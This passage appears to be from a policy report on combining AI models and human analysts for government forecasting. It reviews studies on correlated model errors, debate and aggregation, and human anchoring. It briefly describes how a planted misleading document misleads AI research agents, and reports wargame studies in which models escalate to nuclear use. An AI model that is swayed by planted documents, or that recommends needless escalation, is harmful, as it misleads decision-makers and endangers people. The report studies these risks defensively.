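Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation used in the formulas. They asked models which of two answers to a request was better, marked each verdict right or wrong by comparing it with a trusted one, and correlated the models' scores. Among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the mean correlation on 400 pairs of answers was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68. The first three columns of the table give some of their results. The last two follow from the formula for joint errors, assuming that all the models in a group are equally accurate.

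| Models | Accuracy | Error correlation | Two models both wrong | First model's errors that a second would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 53% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 6% | 50% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 5% | 40% |

The correlation between models' errors rises with accuracy, as it did for Kim and colleagues. This is no reason to prefer weak models, because two of the strongest fail together less than a third as often as two of the weakest. It means only that a second strong model adds less to the first.

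Using models from different companies made little difference to how strongly their errors were correlated. Among the six leading models, pairs from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for two Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 for pairs of a leading model and a small open one.

If 0.56 replaces 0.77 in the earlier example of advisers who are each wrong on 100 questions in 1,000, a second model catches 40 of the first one's errors instead of 21. When the two agree, the chance that they are wrong is 6.6%, compared with 10% for one model alone. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for officials and managers, suggests treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel cases as a possible red flag. For yes-or-no questions, this is right only for kinds of question that the models get wrong more often than right, and agreement on other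 kinds is mildly reassuring.

Grading chatbot answers is also very different from judging an enemy's intentions. On a second set of 300 pairs, which concerned safety, the three models were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. The correlation therefore held on one other task, but this doesn't show that it would hold for assessing troop movements.

### Comparing models by compressing their answers

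All these measures need questions with known answers, which governments often lack. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a sign of shared failure in ordinary text. They used file-compression software, which shrinks files by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. For example, if each text shrinks to 1,000 bytes and the two together shrink to 1,600, the second text adds 600 bytes, so the distance between them is 600/1,000, or 0.6.

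Tieman and Markou collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and calculated this distance for all 703 pairs of models. Two texts can also seem close merely because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled distances did not predict.

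They then tested whether the distance predicted shared mistakes on ten separate sets of questions, which each model answered five times. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They subtracted the rate expected from how often each of the two was wrong and how strongly the other 36 models converged on particular wrong answers. The pair's excess shared failure is the remainder, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. It averaged 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 among the most different fifth, which is 48% lower. A standard measure of whether responses had similar meanings showed no such pattern (0.141 and 0.139).

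Pairs of models that are further apart tend to have less excess shared failure, but the relationship is weak. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, Tieman and Markou found a correlation of −0.216 between the rankings of pairs by distance and by excess shared failure, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The estimate was negative on all ten sets of questions, though on six of them the interval included zero. Squaring the correlation shows that distance accounts for roughly 5% of the remaining variation in the ranking. Distance may therefore help to narrow a long list of models, but it is of little use for judging any particular pair.

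The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, more distant models had slightly more shared failure than closer ones. The expected rate comes from the other models, so a mistake common to all 38 counts as normal and is largely left out of the excess. A pair with half the excess therefore does not have half the shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou left open whether choosing distant models would make a group of them more reliable.

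### Whether hard questions explain the pattern

As with the separately written programs, uneven question difficulty alone could make models fail together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used a method from educational testing that treats the chance of a right answer as depending on the model's ability, how easy the question is, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all three from the pattern of right and wrong answers. After they adjusted for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

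A second experiment gave a reason to distrust the first. When Jo and colleagues applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost unrelated, which is implausible. As they added other companies' models, correlations among the OpenAI models emerged. If every model in the sample fails a question, the method treats the question as very hard and the shared failure as expected. It can therefore miss the similarity between models when the whole sample is similar. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

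Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations for the Helm models. The models on Hugging Face formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built the models more than what they were good at, and the researchers concluded that some of the similarity was real.

Hossain and colleagues avoided part of the problem by estimating question difficulty from the small open models and applying those estimates to the leading ones. The correlation among the leading models stayed at about 0.47. This is evidence that they have more in common than trouble with hard questions, although a question that strong models get wrong is not necessarily one that weak models get wrong.

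The uncorrected figure is still the right one for estimating how much protection a cabinet has. Two models that miss an invasion because it was hard to foresee leave ministers as badly informed as two that share a blind spot. The cause of the shared mistakes matters when the government decides how to respond. Replacing the second model with another adviser will achieve little if the questions are hard for everyone, but a human team is worth its cost if the models fail on questions that human analysts get right.

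### Leaked answers

A government that wants a figure for its own work would naturally put old questions to the models and compare their answers with what happened. But the models may have learned the outcomes in training. Officials could then conclude that two models seldom miss the same surprise attacks, when both are only recalling attacks covered in their training data.

Spiro tried to address this by excluding 154 questions on which all three models were right and almost certain. The correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, so obvious recall had not produced the result. However, this rule misses fainter memories, which can still have a large effect. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that if leaked information moves a forecast halfway towards the true outcome, it halves the error and so removes three quarters of the squared error.

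They also trained two copies of one model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of the questions. At the highest dose, that copy's advantage was about 13 times as large on the fifth of questions the other copy found hardest as on the easiest fifth. Leaks therefore inflate models' scores most on surprising events, where a cabinet most needs to know the models' weaknesses.

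Some common precautions don't work:

- Comparing scores before and after the date when a model's training data ends can mislead. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models looked contaminated on questions they could not have seen, because models know more about events close to that date.
- Telling a model to ignore what it learned later fails because models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).
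- Limiting a web search to old pages lets later knowledge through. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, and the results gave prominence to the virology institute that became famous only in the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Given that the test is taking place in 2025 and uses only settled questions, a model can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

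### A procedure for a government's own questions

A government could measure the correlation as follows:

1. Officials list every question of one kind that departments put to their analysts in a fixed period, including the dull ones. They keep the original wording and write down a fixed set of possible answers.
2. They keep only questions whose outcomes became known after the release date of every model in the test. The date when a company says its training data ends is less safe, because models sometimes know of later events. They also drop any question that could have been settled by now in only one way.
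3. They give each model the reports that analysts had at the time, with web search switched off, and ask each question several times in separate sessions. They change the order of the options, because a shared preference for one answer letter can look like a shared mistake, as Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found.
4. For each pair of models, they count the questions that each got wrong, the questions that both got wrong, and how often both gave the same wrong answer. If each model is wrong on 40 of 400 questions and both are wrong on 22, the correlation is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.5.
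5. They repeat the calculation with an allowance for difficulty, estimated from a wider range of models. If the two results differ, they read the shared mistakes to find out why. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the models, questions and baselines on stated grounds, then checking whether the conclusion survives a change of baseline.

When measuring how often models make the same mistakes, the number of mistakes matters more than the number of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude on 46 hard science questions, but both models were wrong on only 12, too few to conclude firmly whether they shared wrong answers more often than chance. The table shows roughly what a government could expect if each model is wrong on 10% of questions and the true correlation is 0.5.

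| Questions | Errors by each model | Errors in common | 95% margin for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 or 6 | ±0.28 |
| 400 | 40 | 22 | ±0.14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 55 | ±0.09 |

With 100 questions, officials could barely distinguish a second model with a correlation of 0.56 from a human team with a correlation of 0.2. With 400, they could usually tell them apart. These margins of error assume that the questions are unrelated. Twenty questions about the same border crisis may provide little more information than one, because a model that misjudges the crisis will get most of them wrong. Officials should therefore calculate the margin of error by resampling whole crises instead of single questions.

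Comparing the models with human analysts is also difficult. ChatGPT could not have influenced assessments written before its launch in November 2022, but the training data of today's models may include how those events turned out. If the questions are too recent to be in the training data, the analysts may have used AI to answer them. The way to avoid both problems is to start now with new questions. A human team and each model answer separately, an official seals the answers, and somebody scores them when the outcomes are known. At 20 questions a month, reaching 400 would take 20 months, and departments would probably have changed models by then. A ministry that wants a figure sooner has to pool its questions with other departments or accept a wider margin of error.

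## Choosing and combining different AI models

A ministry that needs 20 months to measure how often its models are wrong on the same questions must still choose which models to consult in the meantime. The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again, which requires no new contract or security clearance, but one experiment suggests that ten such opinions are worth little more than one.

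In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, trade in a prediction market. Traders in such a market buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, and the price is the group's estimate of how likely that answer is. Each copy started with $100, saw the current price, and bet only when its own confidence was higher than that price. Each trial had 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, on subjects that many people have mistaken beliefs about.

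The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one copy working alone scored 70.2%. The margin of error was about five points, so this does not show that the market was worse, but ten useful advisers should have been clearly better than one. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula for the effective number of advisers, the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were worth about 1.5. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about popular misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation.

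Making the copies answer more randomly helped up to a point. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and lowered accuracy by about two points. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62% because the copies differed mainly by making new mistakes.

A government that wants more from a second model also has to change the developer, the country of origin, the training, the instructions, the language, the documents the model reads, or the tools it can use.

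### Developer, country and training

A second model from a different developer is less likely to repeat the first model's errors than a copy is. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.40 among four small models from different companies, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. The leading models have more in common. Hossain and colleagues found that three of them, from different companies, made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

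A model's country of origin turns out to be a poor guide for choosing models, although Joanna Bryson prefers models from different countries. The largest test on foreign policy is a benchmark by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state that has rejected a border treaty must either accept the existing border or move troops into the disputed area. The researchers swapped different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024.

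The two most aggressive models were Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's larger Llama recommended force much less often than the small one, so two models from the same company differed more than some models from rival companies. The advice also varied by country. When the only choices were force and no force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. Differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation.

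In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the briefings and lists of options that students had used in four crisis exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. For each country or organization, a player chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. France's Mistral behaved much like the American models Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The outliers were the Chinese model Qwen and the American model Grok. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, as the crises became more complicated. All six models also chose harsher actions in the second round.

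Forecasting tests show a similar pattern. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination lowered its score by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100, although Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could stand in for the other. The best combination did not include the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

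Training can make models more alike or less alike. Begin and colleagues compared the same open models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models have rated highly. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Because they compared copies of the same model, this doesn't show that models from different companies converge. On the other hand, two of the five places in Aitchison and colleagues' best team went to a model that they had trained specially on forecasting questions.

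CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* advises security agencies to tailor models to their own strategic needs. That could correct an unwanted bias. But if every ministry tailors its model to the same national doctrine, the models will probably lose some of the differences that make it useful to have several.

### Instructions and language

Changing a model's instructions can alter its advice more than switching to a different model does. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

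Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so Claude did this 12 times and GPT-5.2 did it 9 times. A deadline made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may account for part of the change. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

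In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a calmer result than Payne from a game in which the players wrote their own moves. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and cannot say which difference from Payne's design explains the calmer result. Still, a defence ministry that asks how to prevail and a foreign ministry that asks how to avoid war may get opposite advice from the same model.

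Milder changes to the instructions can also reduce shared errors. When Begin and colleagues gave their ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

Language can matter as much as the goal. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory. The table shows how often four of the models launched when their side was already winning and had no need to. Each percentage is based on 30 runs.

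| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |

Japanese made all three Claude models more restrained, but five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. A ministry could therefore get a different recommendation from a model it already has by changing the language. But it could not assume that a second language would bring more caution, since French raised Gemini Pro's launch rate from 53% to 100%.

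### The shared briefing file

None of these changes helps much if every model reads the same briefing file and the file is wrong. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models had each answered correctly without help, then added a passage containing a false statement. The models switched to the planted wrong answer 75% of the time. Even if two models were misled independently, both would give the planted answer about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). A passage that was true but did not apply to the question misled the models 29% of the time. The record of earlier exercises on the border was also true but did not apply, because this time the brigades had brought field hospitals.

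An enemy could mislead an AI adviser by planting a single document. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six set-ups of AI systems that read sources and write reports. None reached the false conclusion when no misleading document was present. One misleading document led them to it in 54.7% of cases on average, and adding up to four more made little difference.

A government might try to avoid this by giving each model a different part of the file, but the models then have to put the parts together. In an experiment in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of a small model each saw part of the evidence about four candidates and then debated. They chose the right candidate 18% of the time, worse than guessing. One copy that had all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. It seems better to let each model read everything, and to have at least one search the original reports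 instead of relying on a summary. Officials can also remove one report at a time and ask again. If removing a report completely changes the forecast, somebody should check that report first.

Tools could help for a similar reason. Software that counts vehicles in a new satellite image, for example, adds information that the file lacks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists outside checking among the few conditions under which models can gain from working together. But none of the crisis simulations varied the models' tools, so there is no measurement of how much tools would change this kind of advice.

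### Caution and accuracy

The crisis simulations mostly measured what models recommend, and a recommendation combines a belief about the facts with a willingness to take risks. The simulations therefore don't show that a cabinet can get independent advice by pairing a cautious model with an aggressive one. Suppose that two models both put the chance of an attack at 10% when the true chance is 70%. One recommends calling up reservists whenever the chance is above 5%, the other only when it is above 30%. They give opposite advice, but both have made the same mistake about the chance of an attack. Jensen and colleagues say that their scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model is accurate.

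In Payne's games, two models with different temperaments made the same error. Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk" and Gemini "the madman", yet both misjudged GPT-5.2 in games with a deadline. Claude, close to total victory, took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before a nuclear strike destroyed Gemini's side.

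Ministries can separate disagreements about what is likely from differences in risk tolerance by asking each model for a probability first and a recommendation afterwards. Differences in the probabilities are worth investigating as possible errors, but differences in the recommendations may only reflect how much risk each model accepts. Ministers should decide for themselves how much risk to take.

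### One border question, several ways to combine the answers

Suppose that three models from different companies use the reports on the two brigades to estimate the chance of an attack within a month. Model A's estimate is 10% and model B's is 20%. Model C's is 60%, because it alone took the field hospitals into account. The cabinet has decided to call up reservists if the chance is above 25%.

| Method | Result | Call up reservists? |
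|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on whether an attack is likely | Two to one against | No |
| Median | 20% | No |
| Simple average | 30% | Yes |
| Average with 60% of the weight on C, because of its better record | 42% | Yes |
| Debate in which C persuades the others | Perhaps 55% | Yes |
| Debate in which C gives way | Perhaps 15% | No |
| Separate answers with reasons | 10%, 20% and 60% | Ministers first ask about the hospitals |

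The same three answers lead to opposite decisions depending on how they are combined. A government therefore has to choose its method before a crisis, or ministers can pick the one that gives the decision they want. The vote and the averages also leave out the reason for C's high estimate.

Showing the answers separately is the only method in the table that reliably keeps the hospitals in view. It takes more of ministers' time and lets them pick whichever answer agrees with them, as the South Korean politicians did with Gemini's different answers. An official can reduce both problems by adding one line on what the models disagree about and what evidence would settle the disagreement.

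### Votes and averages

Simple ways of combining models tend to match the best model rather than beat it. *ForecastGym* (2026) scored four models' forecasts by their average squared error, where lower is better. The best model scored 0.217, while the average of the four forecasts scored 0.219 and their median scored 0.215. The price on a real prediction market scored 0.176, and mixing the models' forecasts into it slightly increased the error.

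Giving better models more weight can improve a combined forecast. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could together match a stronger one. The researchers compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups, using half of the questions to learn the weights and the other half to test them. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster, but the researchers identified these pairs with hindsight. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest forecaster with learned weights, and only 6% did with a plain average. Combining more than three forecasters brought no consistent gain.

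Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to pick whichever of three models' answers was most likely to be right. The program beat the strongest model by 4.6 percentage points and a majority vote by 8.1, so the vote did about 3.5 points worse than the strongest model alone. This method would be difficult for a cabinet to use because learning the weights requires many past questions with known answers. Each of Peng and colleagues' groups had more than a thousand such questions.

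Asking several models usually works better than asking one model repeatedly. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) found this for a wide range of model groups, though it suggests that using the strongest model alone may be preferable for narrow tasks where people know which model that is.

### Debate between models

In a debate, each model reads the others' answers and may revise its own, usually over several rounds. This seems to suit the border question, because model C could point out the hospitals to A and B. But models also give up correct answers when others disagree.

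Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model debate 250 difficult exam questions. They were right 56.7% of the time, no better than a vote among independent answers that took less computing. After debate, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. This matters more than the accuracy for a cabinet that relies on disagreement as a warning, because debate removed the warning in many of the cases where it was needed.

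The same paper proves that debaters who have all read the same material cannot give each other any information about the answer that the material did not contain. A debater may still notice something it had overlooked, as it might by thinking for longer. The paper also works out when a round of debate does harm. If, to use invented rates, each round corrects 20% of the debaters who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right, a panel that starts with 50% right gains 10 points and loses 5, rising to 55%. A panel that starts with 90% right gains 2 points and loses 9, falling to 83%. Further rounds move both panels towards 67%, where gains and losses balance, so at these rates debate harms any panel that starts above that level.

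Debate between different models has produced both good and bad results. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a mixed group of eight beat the best single model by 14 points on formal logic.

 

*Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found that a panel of three models that criticized each other's work beat its strongest member. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), however, mixed teams did worse than copies of their better member in six of eight comparisons, scoring 33.7% against 58.8% in one of them. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed debates only occasionally beat the best debate among copies. One possible explanation is that a correct step in a logic problem is easy to recognize once written down, which is seldom true of a forecast about a neighbouring country's intentions.

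*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna et al., 2026) examined where the gains from combining different models come from. It put two copies of one model in a debate with a different model, mostly on mathematics problems, and compared the result with a debate among three copies. After one exchange, the copies gained 9.6 points on average when the different model was more accurate than they were, and 0.5 when it was less accurate. The copies were mostly adopting the stronger model's answers, and in the five settings with full data, the majority never did better than the most influential member had done. A government that knows which model is stronger could therefore ask that model alone, at a fraction of the cost.

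Borrowing also creates a risk. When Nilayam and colleagues told the newcomer to defend a plausible wrong answer, the copies ended up about three points less accurate on average than when they debated only each other. An enemy who tampered with the most persuasive model on a panel could use it to mislead the others.

If a ministry wants the models to debate, it should record each model's answer before the debate and show ministers both that answer and the final one. Ministers could then see that model C began at 60% and ask what changed its estimate.

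### When the second model is weaker

The models whose errors differ most from a leading model's are often much less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debating with a weaker model can make a stronger one perform worse than it does alone. In one test by Nilayam and colleagues, however, adding a weaker model did no overall harm. The model was 10.8 points less accurate than the two copies of another model that it joined. With it on the panel, the share of wrong answers that the copies corrected rose by 9.7 points, but the share of right answers that they abandoned rose by 9.3, so the panel gained almost nothing.

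A weaker second model can still improve an average, within a limit that depends on how correlated the two models' errors are. Suppose the second model's typical error is k times the first's and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The squared error of a plain average is then (1 + k² + 2ρk)/4 times the first model's, so the average is better than the first model alone only if k is less than √(3 + ρ²) − ρ. If the government can find the best weights, the second model is useful as long as k is less than 1/ρ.

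| Correlation | Largest useful k, plain average | Largest useful k, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 5.00 |
| 0.56 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between forecasting errors. At that correlation, a plain average of two models is worse than the better model alone even if the other model's typical error is only 15% larger. This fits Peng and colleagues' results, in which a plain average did at least as well as both of its members for 66% of pairs, and a combination with learned weights did so for 96%.

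A weaker model catches more of a leading model's mistakes than a second leading model does, but it also raises many more false alarms. At the error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, a second leading model would catch 32 of the first one's 80 mistakes in 1,000 questions and raise 32 false alarms. A small open model, wrong on about 340 questions, would catch 44 and raise 304 false alarms. Catching each of the 12 extra mistakes would therefore take more than 20 extra reviews. A ministry might accept that for the few questions a year that involve a risk of war, but officials who had to review a third of all their answers would soon start ignoring the alarms.

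Using a single model is better when a long record of scored answers shows that it is clearly the best at the kind of question being asked, and when nobody will have time to look into disagreements between models. Translating documents or summarizing statutes may meet both conditions. Forecasting an invasion meets neither. No ministry has seen enough invasions to know which model predicts them best.

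## Keeping a human team independent of the AI

A human team can catch mistakes that all the leading models share, provided its members reach their own judgement before they learn the models' answer. Analysts who have read an AI's forecast can no longer judge independently of it, so the safeguard depends mainly on the order in which people do the work.

### The sealed judgement

For the brigades on the border, the order would be as follows:

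1. An official outside the team writes a question with a clear test and a date, such as whether the brigades will cross the border within 30 days. The team and the AI receive the same wording. If the ministry consulted the AI first, its answer could influence what the ministry asked the team.
2. The team receives the original reports and images instead of a summary. A summary that left out the field hospitals would mislead the team and the AI alike.
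3. Each member privately writes down a probability and the main reasons for it. Otherwise, members may drift towards the view of whoever speaks first or ranks highest.
4. The members discuss the question and write a joint judgement. It gives a probability, the evidence that mattered most, and what they expect to see next if they are right. Anyone who still disagrees adds a separate figure.
5. The outside official records the time and locks the document, so that nobody can adjust it later to fit the AI's answer or the outcome.
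6. The team then sees the AI's answer. It may write a second judgement explaining any change of mind, but the first one stays as it was.
7. Ministers receive the AI's answer, the sealed judgement and any revision together.

The team has to give a number because "a real possibility of attack" could mean 20% or 70%, and ministers need to know how far the team's estimate is from the AI's 10%. Unlike a devil's advocate, the team is not told to disagree, so a gap between the two estimates is a reason to look again at the evidence.

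Step 6 carries some risk, but leaving it out would waste information. The AI may have found a report that the team overlooked, and the team's revised judgement will often be more accurate than its first. Ministers also need the first judgement because it is the only one the AI could not have influenced.

### How far AI advice moves people

Psychologists who study advice use the same order, because they need a first answer on record to measure the advice's effect. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, participants made a financial decision and rated their confidence in it before seeing an AI message. They could then confirm or change their decision.

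*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology specialists revised their assessments after seeing an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway toward the AI's assessment, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. They moved further under time pressure, which a cabinet's analysts would also feel in a border crisis.

A doctor who moves halfway may be doing the right thing, since the average of two decent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. But a team that is meant to be independent loses most of its value as a check if it does the same. Suppose the team and the AI are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. If the team moves halfway towards the AI's estimate, the correlation between its new errors and the AI's rises to √((1 + 0.2)/2), or 0.77, which is as high as between two commercial models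 in Spiro's data. In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, that increase reduced the number of the AI's 100 errors that the team caught from 72 to 21.

People probably respond to human advice much as they do to AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examined data from an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who gave people advice labelled as coming from a person or an AI. People changed their minds similarly under either label. Step 3 is needed because a confident head of team can draw the others toward one view as effectively as a chatbot can, and so can an analyst who mentions the AI's view without naming its source.

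The closest evidence on national security staff comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Cadets had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. They answered, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education and had done the same task in 2022.

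On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in technology and decision-making may explain the gap, but they did not test this. The task, identifying a wing shape in ten seconds, is also very different from judging a neighbour's intentions over several days.

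The cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers, but they switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but it means that an official who praises the AI's record when introducing its answer will probably move the team further towards that answer. Any such praise should therefore come after step 5.

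In both groups, people also did not switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, although Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect confidence in the first answer more than distrust of the AI. A team that has signed and sealed a judgement has a further reason to defend it, so someone outside the team should judge which answer fits the evidence better.

### How AI gets back in unnoticed

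A ministry can forbid the team to open a chatbot and still give it material that AI has already shaped.

Collection tools are the hardest to avoid. The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and other software to find possible targets in large amounts of data. According to Kahn and colleagues, one Army corps used it with only twenty people and performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. No government will hire nearly two thousand more people so that its independent team can look at every image by hand. But if the software fails to flag the field hospitals, both the team and the AI adviser will miss them. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors, because participants always received a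 recommendation when they had a chance to change an answer.

A practical compromise is to let software sort the material while the team checks a random sample of what it discarded. If analysts find a field hospital in a sample of 200 rejected images, they know the filter is unsafe for this question. A clean sample is weaker evidence that the filter is safe, because if one rejected image in a thousand shows a hospital, a sample of 200 will miss them all more than 80% of the time.

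Relying on machine translation can also weaken the team's independence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI forecasting agent that interpreted election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. A human team with no Amharic reader would need a machine translation of the same documents, and a mistranslated word could mislead both the team and the agent. The team needs its own readers for the languages that matter most. For the others, it can ask a human translator to check the few passages its judgement depends on.

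A ministry can ban AI summaries more easily in its own work than in the reports it receives. Reports from think tanks, allied governments and consultants may contain unlabelled paragraphs drafted by an AI. The team cannot reject every recent outside report, but it can treat them as pointers to evidence and trace each important claim back to a document, an image or a named witness. This also helps the team notice when several reports repeat one source, which was a problem long before AI.

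Finally, team members may use AI privately. Conflicting accounts of the German digital minister's habits suggest that ministries already know little about this. Experimental evidence suggests that a ban reduces private use without ending it. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of online workers used a language model for a summarizing task when nobody had told them whether they could. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Those workers were anonymous and gained by finishing quickly. Analysts who broke a ban would risk their careers, but they also face deadlines, and by 2026 the tools had become much better and more familiar.

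A government could use a training exercise to measure how often its analysts, when short of time, use an AI tool they are not supposed to use. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game that could be adapted for this. Participants play city managers and make a forecast, and in one part of the game they can get advice from a personal AI only by entering a code within a time limit.

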